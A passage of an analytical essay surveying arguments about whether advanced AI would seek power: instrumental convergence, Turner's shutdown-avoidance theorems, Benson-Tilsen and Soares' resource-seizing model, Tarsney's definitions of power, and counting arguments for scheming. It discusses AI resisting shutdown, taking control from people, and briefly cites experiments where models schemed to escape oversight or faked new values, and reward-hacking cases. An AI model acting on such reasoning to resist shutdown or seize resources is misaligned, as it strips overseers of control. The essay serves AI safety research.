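This answers part of the bank robbery objection. An AI with scruples about lying or stealing would reject some routes to power, but with enough routes available, it may find one that involves neither. Thorstad's remark that most people don't want to rule the world is about the result, which is the same by every route. Carlsmith's framework allows for this, since an AI can dislike power itself. Such an AI wouldn't take over however easy it was, and neither would the AI fetching milk, which would gain nothing by it.

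Carlsmith also doubts that an AI could so easily get around its inhibitions about how it takes power. Developers who controlled those inhibitions could forbid lying, manipulation, hacking and anything people wouldn't approve of at the time, which would block most routes to takeover. And if takeover isn't easy, Carlsmith says, it is difficult to infer that an AI will attempt it just because it would be useful, and one has to examine the AI's actual options. By default, an AI's training might leave it quite uninterested in a 1 per cent chance of world domination that required a lot of lying and murder.

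Carlsmith thinks we may well be able to avoid a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage, because the first superintelligence would arrive in a world with many other capable AI systems already in it. But people would then depend on those systems to keep each other in check, and the systems might cooperate against them or stop obeying one after another. Carlsmith still thinks the default path leads to a situation where humanity keeps its power only if AI systems choose not to take it or efforts to restrict them succeed. Tarsney similarly concludes that absolute or nearly absolute power would tempt most agents, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

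Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who are pessimistic about giving powerful AI systems the goals people intend, responded to an objection much like Thorstad's. A critic had pointed out that countries also seek power but don't normally destroy all their rivals. The philosophers agreed that instrumental convergence may not lead to catastrophe. But they argued that countries keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires rivals of roughly comparable strength, and that people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

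They also suggested strengthening the argument with assumptions about how people will treat AI systems. If developers constantly destroy and replace them, take the product of their work and frustrate most of their goals, then a desire to survive is more likely to lead to disaster. In the employee example, her ordinary life would then be worth much less than 40, so a smaller chance of success would justify the theft. This is a sensible repair, but it abandons the aim of predicting what an AI will do merely from the fact that it has goals.

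### Slight and serious misalignment

Many people reach the catastrophic conclusion by another route, which Thorstad calls the *argument from misalignment*. An AI is misaligned, roughly, if it has goals that people wouldn't want it to have. The argument is that developers will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

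Thorstad objects that "misaligned" covers too much. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. It would not be surprising if developers deployed systems like that, but their doing so would give us no reason to expect a catastrophe. The argument works only if the misalignment is much worse, and Thorstad describes two ways it could be. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the AI minds some kinds of human disempowerment much less than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering people.

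People usually give two reasons for expecting AIs to have bad goals. The first is that developers may reward the wrong thing. In one example, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. The second is that an AI may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and when they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Defenders add that such errors may be hard to spot, especially if an AI has a reason to hide its goals.

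Thorstad accepts that some errors of both kinds will occur and escape notice, but doubts that they will be large enough to support the argument. The frightening examples tend to involve crude instructions, like Stuart Russell's imaginary system that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. A superintelligent system might not need its goals stated so crudely, and Thorstad notes that even current language models have considerable moral understanding. Thorstad also expects that training on a wider range of situations will make goals less likely to go wrong in new ones. The agent that collected keys was very simple, and no known case of a misgeneralised goal comes close to what the argument requires.

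Defenders can reply that a system may be able to explain exactly why people object to something and still have no motive to avoid it, which the orthogonality thesis allows. Cappelen and colleagues also cite experiments in which leading models schemed to escape oversight or pretended to have accepted new values. These failures are more worrying than a bucket over the head because the models acted strategically against the people supervising them, though they fall far short of disempowering humanity.

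I think defenders can give a stronger answer by using Thorstad's own definition of rapid swamping, which depends on how much of a goal is achievable.

Suppose an AI assigns one point to every extra cup of green tea that people drink and minus a billion points to disempowering humanity. While it can influence only a million cups, it leaves people in charge. Once it can take control and make them drink an extra ten billion cups, it gains a net nine billion points by doing so. Its values are the same as before, and their seemingly slight misalignment was harmless only because the AI was weak.

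This depends on the AI valuing the ten-billionth cup as much as the first. If each extra cup mattered less than the one before, their total value might never reach a billion. Even so, good behaviour in small matters is poor evidence of how an AI would weigh large ones. Thorstad is right that the argument from misalignment leaves out the degree of misalignment. But how much misalignment is too much depends partly on what the AI can do, so its goals alone can't settle the question.

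### What it takes to promote a goal

Gallow and Thorstad mostly do not dispute the first half of Bostrom's sentence, but Sharadin does, at least in the form that would make it frightening. Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal, so almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to do this. Sharadin accepts the link between reasons and promotion, and asks what "promotes" means.

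On the *probabilistic* account, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely. The difficulty is choosing the baseline for that comparison. Sharadin imagines Artie, a job applicant who will certainly get the job by writing to either the department chair or the dean. Artie writes to the chair, but would otherwise have written to the dean. If the baseline is what would have happened otherwise, writing to the chair doesn't make getting the job any more likely, so it apparently doesn't promote that goal, even though it guarantees success.

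Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative. Writing to the chair promotes getting the job if the alternative is writing to the college president, who would turn Artie down, but not if the alternative is writing to the dean.

Reasons are then also relative to an alternative, and can sound alarming when it is left out. In Sharadin's example, a man called Brett can eat either people or poison. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he eats the people. Saying only that "Brett has a reason to eat people" would be misleading, because his reason is to eat people rather than poison. That should worry his neighbours only if he is likely to face that choice.

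Sharadin applies the same test to resources. Acquiring an extreme amount rather than none promotes almost any goal, but an agent that can also acquire a moderate amount needn't do anything dangerous. Acquiring an extreme amount rather than a moderate one would be dangerous, but many goals don't benefit from it. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

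On the *fit-based* account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the goal. An agent that wants to count all the sand on a beach promotes its goal with every grain it counts. Owning more resources doesn't make the world more like one with a fully counted beach, so acquiring them doesn't promote that agent's goal. Acquiring resources promotes a goal only if the goal itself involves resources.

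That result is better evidence about the fit-based account than about AI. Instrumental reasons are largely reasons to do things that will help later, and buying a counting machine is an obvious example for an agent that wants to count sand. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters of the account usually combine it with a probabilistic one, so that an agent also has reason to do what raises its chance of success. But then the argument again depends on comparing alternatives.

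The comparison of extreme and moderate resources is much more persuasive, though it doesn't really depend on a theory of promotion. An expected-utility maximiser compares all its options anyway, so what matters is how often the extreme option is best. It isn't best for someone buying gum right now. Without the hurry, a determined maximiser might use the million dollars to become slightly more certain of getting the gum, just as Bostrom's agent might keep recounting its 32 paperclips. But a deadline or a downside to acquiring the money can outweigh that tiny gain.

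Bostrom's main examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, where more resources always allow more progress. Sharadin grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent with such a goal would be frightening. But Bostrom's conclusion is about almost all goals, and nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. Sharadin then partly withdraws the concession, because even if having extreme resources may be better for such a goal than having moderate ones, *pursuing* them is harder and can fail in worse ways. Sharadin would like to have many millions of dollars, for example, but would rather not pursue them.

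This is Gallow's point about becoming a billionaire, and the reply about resources becoming easier to acquire applies here too. An agent that could acquire them quickly and with little risk would have less reason to settle for a moderate amount, provided it had a use for more.

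## Keeping options open and holding power over people

An agent that seeks power does not necessarily seek power over people. "Power" has at least three senses in this debate, and an argument that works for one may fail for another. *Effectiveness* is the ability to get what one wants. *Options* are the range of things one could bring about, wanted or not. *Control* is power over other people, who can get what they want only if whoever controls them allows it. A monk who wants only to meditate is very effective, but has few options and controls nobody. A lottery winner has many options but also controls nobody. A prison guard controls dozens of people but may lack the money and free time to do much else.

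Gallow's remark about birthday candles is about power as effectiveness, which is useful by definition. But what counts as power in this sense depends on what the agent wants, so we can't tell what an AI's power would consist of until we know its goals. We also have no reason to think that the AI gains this kind of power only when people lose it.

More options may not always be useful. Gallow points out that a longer menu takes longer to read, and that people with fewer options may resent someone who has more. The extra time would hardly matter for a fast machine, but resentment could be a serious problem for an AI that still depended on people.

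Many competing AI systems could leave people with little power, even if no single system ruled over the rest. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of chimpanzees, which have little power compared with humans even though no one person or institution rules the world.

An agent can also have every option without controlling anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would accept any other topping one of them suggested. Each friend can be sure of getting any pizza, without reducing the others' options. But when people want different things and refuse to give way, one person can be sure of an outcome only if the others can't prevent it.

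Some formal work supports this. The LessWrong post *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports a proof that POWER, Turner's measure of how well an agent could do on average across many goals, is scarce in games where the players' payoffs add up to a constant (such as two people dividing ten coins). The proof doesn't apply to games where all players receive the same payoff, and the post suggests that scarcity depends more generally on how much the players' goals agree. An AI that is trying to help one person can still reduce other people's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) models an assistant that serves one person and affects a bystander, and weighs the influence the bystander loses against any gained as a side effect.

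### From avoiding shutdown to taking resources

The theorems of Turner and colleagues show that an agent often does best to avoid shutdown and keep more options open. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that agents will take control from humanity. Thorstad calls substituting one claim for the other *premise shifting*.

In Thorstad's reading, shutdown avoidance enters the argument for catastrophe late, as a reply to the objection that we could simply switch off an AI that tried to disempower humanity. The reply is that the AI would resist, which gives no reason to believe that it would try to disempower anyone in the first place.

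This is mostly right, but it understates how broadly the theorems apply. They cover most reward functions in the relevant environments, including those of agents that don't aim to control people. And an AI that stops its operators from switching it off has taken some control from them. But that may be only a little control, far short of taking over a society.

Turner and colleagues go further in their discussion section, where they imagine designers who expect to deactivate an AI if it misbehaves. They warn that an agent maximising its average reward would generally stop the designers if it could. "Extrapolating from our results", they conjecture that very patient agents that behave optimally will usually try to gain power "by accumulating resources—to the detriment of any other agents". They are right to call this a conjecture, because neither resources nor other agents appear as such in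 the theorems.

Thorstad considers two arguments for the conjecture and rejects both. One is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open. With more resources it can do more, and people can't use those resources to restrict it. Thorstad replies, following Gallow, that disempowering people might itself remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad adds that an agent may value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

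The reply about lost options is partly convincing. If taking control is permanent, an agent that does so gives up every future in which people remain independent, while an agent that could take control but hasn't still has both kinds of future available. An agent that wants to keep its options open therefore has reason to be *able* to take control, but has reason to take it only if the opportunity might disappear. People might well remove the opportunity, for instance by switching the agent off. Thorstad grants that the argument would succeed if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown.

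The question of degree is harder for defenders to answer, because we can't tell by counting options how much an AI cares about people. Suppose an AI already has a 99 per cent chance of staying on, and seizing everything people own would raise this to 99.9 per cent. An AI that cared nothing about people might do it for that gain alone if it lost little by doing so, but one that cared about them even moderately probably would not.

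The other argument Thorstad considers is that the theorems show agents seeking POWER, and that seeking power is dangerous. Thorstad answers that an agent with more POWER is simply better placed to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. That is correct, and the argument confuses effectiveness with control. But an AI with a good goal could still take control away from people. If it were determined to save the whales, for example, it might take a good deal of control from whalers. The argument is missing the premise that the AI and the people around it want incompatible things and that neither will give way. This may often be true, since people use land and energy that an AI could also use, but it doesn't follow from the theorems.

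### A model in which agents take resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares do put resources in their model, and they let people live where some of the resources are. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Some actions require certain resources, and some produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total value.

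The theorems are about plans that yield more resources than they use, which the paper calls "cheap lunches". For example, building solar panels takes energy, but the panels later produce more than that. Suppose such a plan is available in a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent, and the plan needs only resources that the agent can spare. Then at least one of the agent's best overall plans takes resources from that region. If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, *every* best plan takes some.

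Another theorem covers regions the agent cares about a little. Suppose the best and worst states of a region differ in value by 5, and the agent can achieve at most 100 elsewhere without the region's resources. If it could achieve 108 elsewhere with them, every best plan takes some, because the gain of 8 exceeds the 5 that the agent could lose at most in the region. If it could achieve only 104, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent might still take resources, depending on how much value the region would lose.

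The theorems prove only that a best plan includes at least one action in the region that produces new resources. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources".

The paper gives a stronger result for its worked example, the *Bit Universe*. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to end with as many 1s as possible, but a 1 may count for more in some regions than in others.

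In a small version, people live in a region that starts as 1 0 1 0, and the only other region starts as 0 0 0 0. The agent has no energy to begin with and values each 1 in the other region at one point. Its best plan depends on how much it values a 1 where people live:

| Value of a 1 where people live | People's region at the end | Other region at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X X X X | 1 1 1 1 | 4 |
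| 0.7 | 1 X 1 X | 1 1 1 X | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 X X X | 9 |

An agent that doesn't care about the people's region burns all of it. One that cares somewhat keeps the 1s and burns the 0s. One that cares a lot fills the region with 1s, using energy from elsewhere. None of them leaves the region as 1 0 1 0, so if the people liked it that way, they lose something in every case. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent that values 1s in the people's region leaves at most one 0 there, no matter how much it values the 1s.

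The paper uses the model to answer people who think a superintelligence would ignore Earth because space has so much more energy. An agent that can mine asteroids can also take Earth's resources, so it will leave Earth alone only if taking them would use more resources than it gained. According to the paper, that is unlikely, because each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. The same reasoning applies to trade. A machine would trade with people as long as it gained more by trade than by force, which might stop being true if the machine became much more powerful than all of humanity.

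The model makes it easy for the agent to take everything. The agent can act in every region at once, so work on Earth doesn't distract it from work on the asteroids. It also knows everything it needs to know, and it meets resistance only where a region's rules already include it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they model other agents only in this way, and that their agent stands outside the world it acts on. They wanted a later model to treat powerful rivals properly.

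### Thorstad's objections to the model

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds it unsurprising that an agent that cares nothing for people would treat them badly, and compares this to caring little for coffee beans and grinding them up every morning. This doesn't count against Benson-Tilsen and Soares, since they didn't intend their theorems to surprise anyone.

The theorem about regions the agent cares about a little is more interesting because it involves a trade-off. But everyone sometimes moves resources from one place to another. Thorstad argues that this leads to catastrophe only if the transfer is large enough to disempower humanity permanently and the agent judges it worthwhile. Moral philosophers have proposed several ways to block trades that sacrifice some people for a larger total, such as strict limits on what one may do to people or a cap on how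 much any gain can count. A superintelligent agent might use one of these too.

This leads to what Thorstad calls the *wise fool* problem. The agent is clever enough to overpower humanity despite active resistance, yet too simple to consider the reasons against doing so. Thorstad compares the models with animal psychology. Simple reinforcement learning explains much animal behaviour but only part of human thought, so it would be odd to use such a crude model for an agent that can outwit people.

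This objection to the model is only partly fair. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare a superintelligence to a strong chess program, which we can predict will win even though we can't predict its moves. They do not try to describe how it thinks. Their general theorems, unlike the Bit Universe, also allow the agent to have very complicated values about the state of a region. The theorem about limited concern would not apply to an agent that counted stripping the human region as a large loss.

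Accepting this would mean giving up some of their claims, but not the theorems. The paper concludes that "most agents will have a strong incentive" to acquire resources, but the model includes no way to count agents, so "most" has no definite meaning. The value of a plan in the model also depends only on the final state it produces, so the model can't represent an agent that refuses to steal even when the theft would leave no trace.

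Thorstad also objects to the models' *designer neutrality*, meaning that they include few or no assumptions about the people who build the agent. Designers decide how much the agent values the human region, and they would presumably choose a high value. The agent would then move resources into the region, which doesn't seem catastrophic.

The last row of the table shows why a high value may not be enough. The agent gives people as many 1s as it can, whether or not they want them. Designers therefore need to give the agent a goal that leads it to treat the human region as people would like, as well as making that goal important. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that this would work. They recommend either doing this or building systems that maximise less relentlessly.

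The objection does weaken the inference from the model to the real world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares infer that people would dislike the result partly from the premise that human preferences are "independent of the preferences of" the agent. But designers choose an agent's goals with human preferences in mind so that the two won't be independent. They may fail, and the paper cites other work suggesting that human values are hard to capture, but the theorems don't show how likely failure is.

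The last of these objections, *amorality*, is that the modelled agents lack moral understanding or moral motivation. Thorstad accepts that an agent might understand morality without caring about it, but wants an argument that this will happen. It would not be enough to argue that agents will have a slightly defective morality, since Thorstad admits to having one too.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares can accept all of this, because an agent with good enough moral motivation is an example of their second way out. Their paper holds up well as a warning about what happens if designers build a powerful maximiser with the wrong goal, but less well as a forecast. Its conclusion that powerful systems "will not avert convergent instrumental incentives by default" depends on what developers do by default, and the model doesn't include developers.

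### Tarsney's definition of power

Tarsney wanted a more general result that didn't assume separate regions or rewards that add up over time. In this model, an agent moves through a *decision tree*, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Any complete plan for the tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a *lottery*. For example, a plan that leads to a coin toss between two outcomes gives each a probability of one half and the rest zero. An agent's power at some point in the tree depends on which lotteries it could still choose.

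The agent maximises expected utility, and we know almost nothing about its goals. Tarsney turns this ignorance into three assumptions: swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't make a set of goals any more or less likely, no range of possible goals has zero probability, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney doesn't assume that utilities are spread evenly, or that the utility of one outcome tells us nothing about another's.

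Suppose such an agent has to choose between two positions, one more powerful than the other. Power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each has to hold for every distribution of goals that meets the assumptions. Tarsney then compares four definitions of "more powerful":

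| What the more powerful position offers | How convergent it is |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | Strictly |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Absolutely |
| Every lottery the other offers once some outcomes swap places, and more | Only weakly |
| Every lottery the other offers once some outcomes swap places, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Strictly |

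Choosing a position that offers every lottery another does, plus some extra ones, can't make an agent worse off, but it may not help. An agent that doesn't want any of the extra lotteries is indifferent between the two positions. If the extra lotteries allow the probabilities to be shifted in any direction, every agent gains, because it can always make an outcome it prefers a little more likely.

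The definitions that allow swaps resemble the power-seeking theorems. In the world with three end states, A offers one certain outcome, while the junction offers C, D or any mixture of them. Once A and C swap places, the junction offers everything A does, plus other options.

Tarsney gives an example to show why this sometimes yields only weak convergence. Going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery for going up into the first of these, so going down offers a match for it plus an extra lottery. An agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers 2 to 1. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway, so each direction is equally likely.

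These definitions cover several of the goals on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery left, so survival gives it at least as many options if it could get that same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. All-purpose resources, such as money and energy, may improve the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. Tarsney describes these cases as idealised, especially the one about resources.

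Tarsney denies that the results are tautologies, though the simplest of them are elementary. Tarsney's definitions improve on Gallow's definition of power as effectiveness because they don't refer to the agent's own goals, but they don't completely solve the problem of the birthday candles. Free candles add to the things an agent could bring about, so they can count as power under the definition in the table's first row. They fail the more demanding test in the second row because they don't help with every goal, but most real choices fail that test too.

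### Why we often can't rank options by power

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions, be even weakly convergent, and predict that agents favour the position it ranks strictly higher. The proof uses two positions that appeal to different kinds of agent.

Suppose there are three outcomes. One position lets the agent *veto* an outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The other lets it *promote* an outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It gets an expected utility of 1 from vetoing the bad outcome, compared with 4/5 from promoting a good one. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. It gets 1/2 from vetoing a bad outcome, compared with 3/5 from promoting the one it wants.

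If we rank the veto as more powerful, a population made up almost entirely of agents that are hard to please will usually choose less power. If we rank promotion as more powerful, a population made up almost entirely of agents that are easy to please will do the same. Ranking the two as equal doesn't help, because agents should then be equally likely to choose either. Both populations are compatible with knowing nothing about which outcomes the agents want.

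A little more information can solve the problem. Suppose an agent values its worst outcome at 0, its best at 1 and the third at *x*. The veto is worth (1 + *x*)/2 and promotion is worth 3/5 + *x*/5, so the agent prefers the veto if *x* is greater than 1/3. If all three utilities are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, two-thirds of agents prefer the veto. But this figure depends on an assumption about goals that Tarsney's definition of ignorance deliberately leaves out.

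### When an agent could have nearly all the power

The ranking problem disappears if one of the positions gives the agent *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent can veto any outcome it dislikes and promote any it likes, so it doesn't matter whether it is easy or hard to please.

Absolute power also simplifies the earlier calculation of how much risk an agent would take. If we set the value of each agent's best outcome at 1, absolute power is worth 1 to every agent, whatever it wants. If trying and failing to get that power is worth 0, an agent that expects 0.4 without trying will accept up to a 60 per cent risk of failure. We still need to know how well the agent expects to do if it doesn't try and how bad failure would be, but not which outcome it wants.

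Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in what an agent can do make only small changes in the value of its position. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope to get close to absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is usually risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Knowing that power is a convergent goal may therefore be little help in predicting what an agent there will do.

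An AI that could bring about almost any outcome would also have power over people who wanted something else, because they couldn't reliably prevent anything it decided to do. They would keep a comparable say only if the AI gave way to them, as the friends ordering pizza give way to one another. In this extreme case, defenders don't need the conjecture about accumulating resources to connect having options with having power over people.

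This answers a good part of Thorstad's charge of premise shifting, but only for expected-utility maximisers that have a real chance of such power. It doesn't show that anyone will build such an agent, or that the agent would use its power badly. Tarsney allows that a well-designed AI might use its power in ways people would welcome.

Tarsney says that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. It would be more informative to know how likely the agent is to seek power when its chance of success is small and failure would leave it much worse off. That calculation requires a well-supported distribution of the goals such an agent might have, and Tarsney leaves it to future research.

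## What a count of possible goals says about a real AI system

The power-seeking theorems are about how many rearrangements of a reward function favour each option. But a developer who trains an AI gets one system with one set of goals, and wants to know what that system will do. Thorstad objects that facts about the rearranged functions are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, and how it would act on rearranged ones tells us little about it.

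Thorstad's example is an agent in a virtual world with eight states. The agent first either shuts itself down for good or enters one of two rooms. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, and two further places. The agent values shutdown at 3, the two places in the left-hand room at 2 each, the two in the right-hand room at 1 each, and the start and both entrances at 0. Thorstad writes these values as (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1). With these values, the agent shuts itself down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s on the right, the agent goes right instead.

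There are 1,680 different ways to arrange these eight numbers, and the 3 stays on shutdown in 210 of them, or one in eight. For a very patient agent, shutdown is strictly best in 321 arrangements, about 19 per cent. This is more than 210 because the 3 sometimes lands on a state the agent only passes through. Most members of this orbit still avoid shutdown, so the theorem holds for it.

One in eight is only a count, and a developer's chances may be very different. If the training method makes each arrangement with the 3 on shutdown a hundred times as likely as each of the others, the chance that the 3 is on shutdown is about 93 per cent.

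Thorstad suggests a charitable way to read the count of possible goals as a warning. An agent that prefers shutdown may be lucky, because a slightly different design or training environment would have given it a rearranged version of its values. If so, we should expect many such agents to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad answers with the example of helping an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, or robbing her, which Thorstad values at −100. Swapping the two values would describe someone who enjoys robbing old ladies and hates helping them. That is half of the possible arrangements, but it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way, even with different parents and a different upbringing. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, helping her is best in only a quarter of the arrangements, but adding crimes to the list hardly makes Thorstad more likely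 to become a criminal.

The example gives little support to Thorstad's further claim that a superintelligent agent, even with imperfect training, would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. We know roughly how human upbringings turn out because we have seen billions of them, but we have no such record for superintelligent agents. An agent could also reach Thorstad's conclusion without caring about it. Thorstad acknowledges that the model used by Turner and colleagues includes neither learning nor training, so it can't show how lucky an agent would have to be.

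### Dreamland

A change to the environment can reverse what the theorems imply about shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that each stand for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any dream state to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. If the agent can also stay where it is, three dream states are enough for Dreamland to contain a copy of either room, so the theorem that favoured the rooms over shutdown now favours Dreamland over the rooms.

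The effect grows with the number of dream states. Suppose Dreamland has 97 dream states and the rooms contain three places where the agent can stay. If all 100 have different rewards, the best one is in Dreamland in 97 per cent of the possible arrangements of those rewards.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. In that case the threat isn't *durable* (hard to fix), because designers could build a Dreamland and teach their agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are all much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second option, but defenders who take it can no longer argue by counting states. If a thousand dream states matter no more than one, then shutdown being a single state is no reason to expect agents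 to avoid it.

I don't think the first option would make anyone safer in practice. An agent that wants paperclips will find none in Dreamland, so it has as much reason to stay out of Dreamland as to avoid shutdown. The 97 per cent are arrangements that give the highest reward to some kind of counting sheep, and nobody is likely to build an agent with those goals. But this supports Thorstad's point about the theorems, because if the count shouldn't reassure us when it favours Dreamland, it shouldn't alarm us when it disfavours shutdown.

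### What counts as a state, and what a goal can be about

Turner had already answered a similar objection in a post called *MDPs are not subjective*. Several people had argued that the theorems depend on arbitrary modelling choices. For example, they argued, a dead end drawn as one state in a diagram might really be a million states that seem alike to us, and most optimal agents would then head for it.

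Turner used to agree, but came to think this was wrong. Whoever builds an agent decides what information it receives, such as camera images or game screens, and what actions it can take. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and what it does, those decisions and the workings of the task determine the states. It would be false to say that being caught by the red ghost in Pac-Man is 5 googolplex different states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), because that is not how the agent receives the game. Turner grants that if it were true, optimal agents would tend to die immediately.

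This answers a critic who redraws the diagram without changing the world, but Thorstad proposes giving the agent a Dreamland that really exists. Turner's concession about the ghost therefore amounts to accepting Thorstad's first option.

The answer is also less useful for agents that see only part of their surroundings. Turner expects the same point to hold for them, but a closed door looks the same to a robot whether or not a technician is behind it. The robot's camera images don't determine what happens next, so a modeller still has to decide which hidden differences to include.

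Turner also replies that realistic goals are about features of the world. Designers reward a football program for touchdowns and a Pac-Man program for eating dots. Nobody could give each of a trillion states its own independent reward, and most shuffles of a sensible reward function produce one that nobody would write. Turner therefore shuffles the weights a goal gives to different features.

Limiting what the agent cares about can make the tendency stronger. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go left to two end states, both marked with triangles, or right to three, two marked with circles and one with a star. If the agent can value each state differently, the theorems guarantee only that going right is best for at least half of each orbit. If it cares only about shapes, there is one shape on the left and two on the right, and the guarantee rises to two-thirds.

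But it can also make the tendency disappear. If an agent's goal distinguishes only between being alive and being dead, swapping the two weights makes death as good as life was before, so each is best under half of the possible weightings. Counting states in the same environment might have favoured survival by 1,000 to 1. For some goals, no swap changes what the agent prefers. Turner considers a program that learns to play the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward that depends on the resources it holds at the end and a weight for each type. If every weight is negative, the program learns to throw its resources away, and swapping the weights doesn't change that.

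Defenders can use features to take Thorstad's second option in a principled way. Suppose an agent's goal treats all 97 dream states as one feature and the three places in the rooms as three more. Dreamland is then best in only a quarter of the ways to assign four different weights to these features, down from 97 per cent. Defenders can therefore say that dream states are much the same without giving up counting altogether.

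The shuffles also become more realistic. A developer might well reward a program for collecting iron in one project and coal in the next. But a medical AI's developer, who might move weight from one disease to another, is unlikely to swap the weights on recovery and death. Turner accepts that the theorems carry over only if the swapped goals are also plausible. Plausibility depends on developers and their training methods, so Turner's replies answer the complaint about arbitrary states much better than the complaint about motivational inertness.

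### Counting arguments and the addition network

The best-known attack on this style of reasoning is about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Carlsmith, who takes the possibility seriously, sets out a counting argument for it. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could do well with almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

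Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to answer them all while getting the 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Almost none of these ways would get even half of the other problems right. The network learned to add, although the counting argument implies that it should have memorised its examples and failed on everything else.

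Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers searched for networks that did almost perfectly on their training data but no better than chance on new data. They found many, often close to the network that normal training produces. Normal training still reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which says to give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. But the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random straight line drawn across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

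| How to choose the line | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Pick both ends at random on the edge of the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles | 1/2 |
| Pick the middle of the line at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

Each method of choosing the line treats some set of possibilities evenly, so the question has no answer until someone specifies the method. Similarly, we can't say how likely a random goal is to be dangerous without saying how training chooses goals. We need a *probability measure*, a rule that gives each set of goals a probability, and a reason to think that training follows it. Gallow, for example, states the measure explicitly.

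### What should we count?

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others replied that the addition example counts the wrong things. Training adjusts the network's internal settings rather than picking from a list of possible answer sheets, and many different settings can produce the same answers.

Suppose training picks a random program 50 bits long. If a program for addition needs only 20 bits, the other 30 can be anything, which leaves about a billion programs that add. A program that memorises the examples and gives one particular set of wrong answers to everything else might need 40 bits, which leaves about a thousand. Addition is then about a million times as likely as that particular set of wrong answers. There may be many kinds of memorising program, but each is so rare that addition can still be more likely than all of them combined.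 Counting programs therefore doesn't imply that networks will fail to generalise.

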